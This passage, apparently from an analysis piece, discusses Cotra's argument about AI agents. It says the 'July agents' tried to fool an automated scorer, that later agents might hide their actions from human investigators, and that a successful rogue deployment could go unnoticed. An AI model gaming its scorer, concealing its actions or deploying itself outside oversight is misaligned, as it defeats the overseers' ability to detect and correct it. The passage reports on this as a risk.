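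Cotra's point about visibility is harder to dismiss. The July agents made little effort to hide from human investigators because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Later agents might hide their actions, so July could be the last warning this clear. If so, developers can't count on learning what they need to know from small, visible failures before a large one. Cotra's six-month forecast ends in late February 2027, but seeing no rogue deployment by then would not prove it wrong, because a successful one would go unnoticed.
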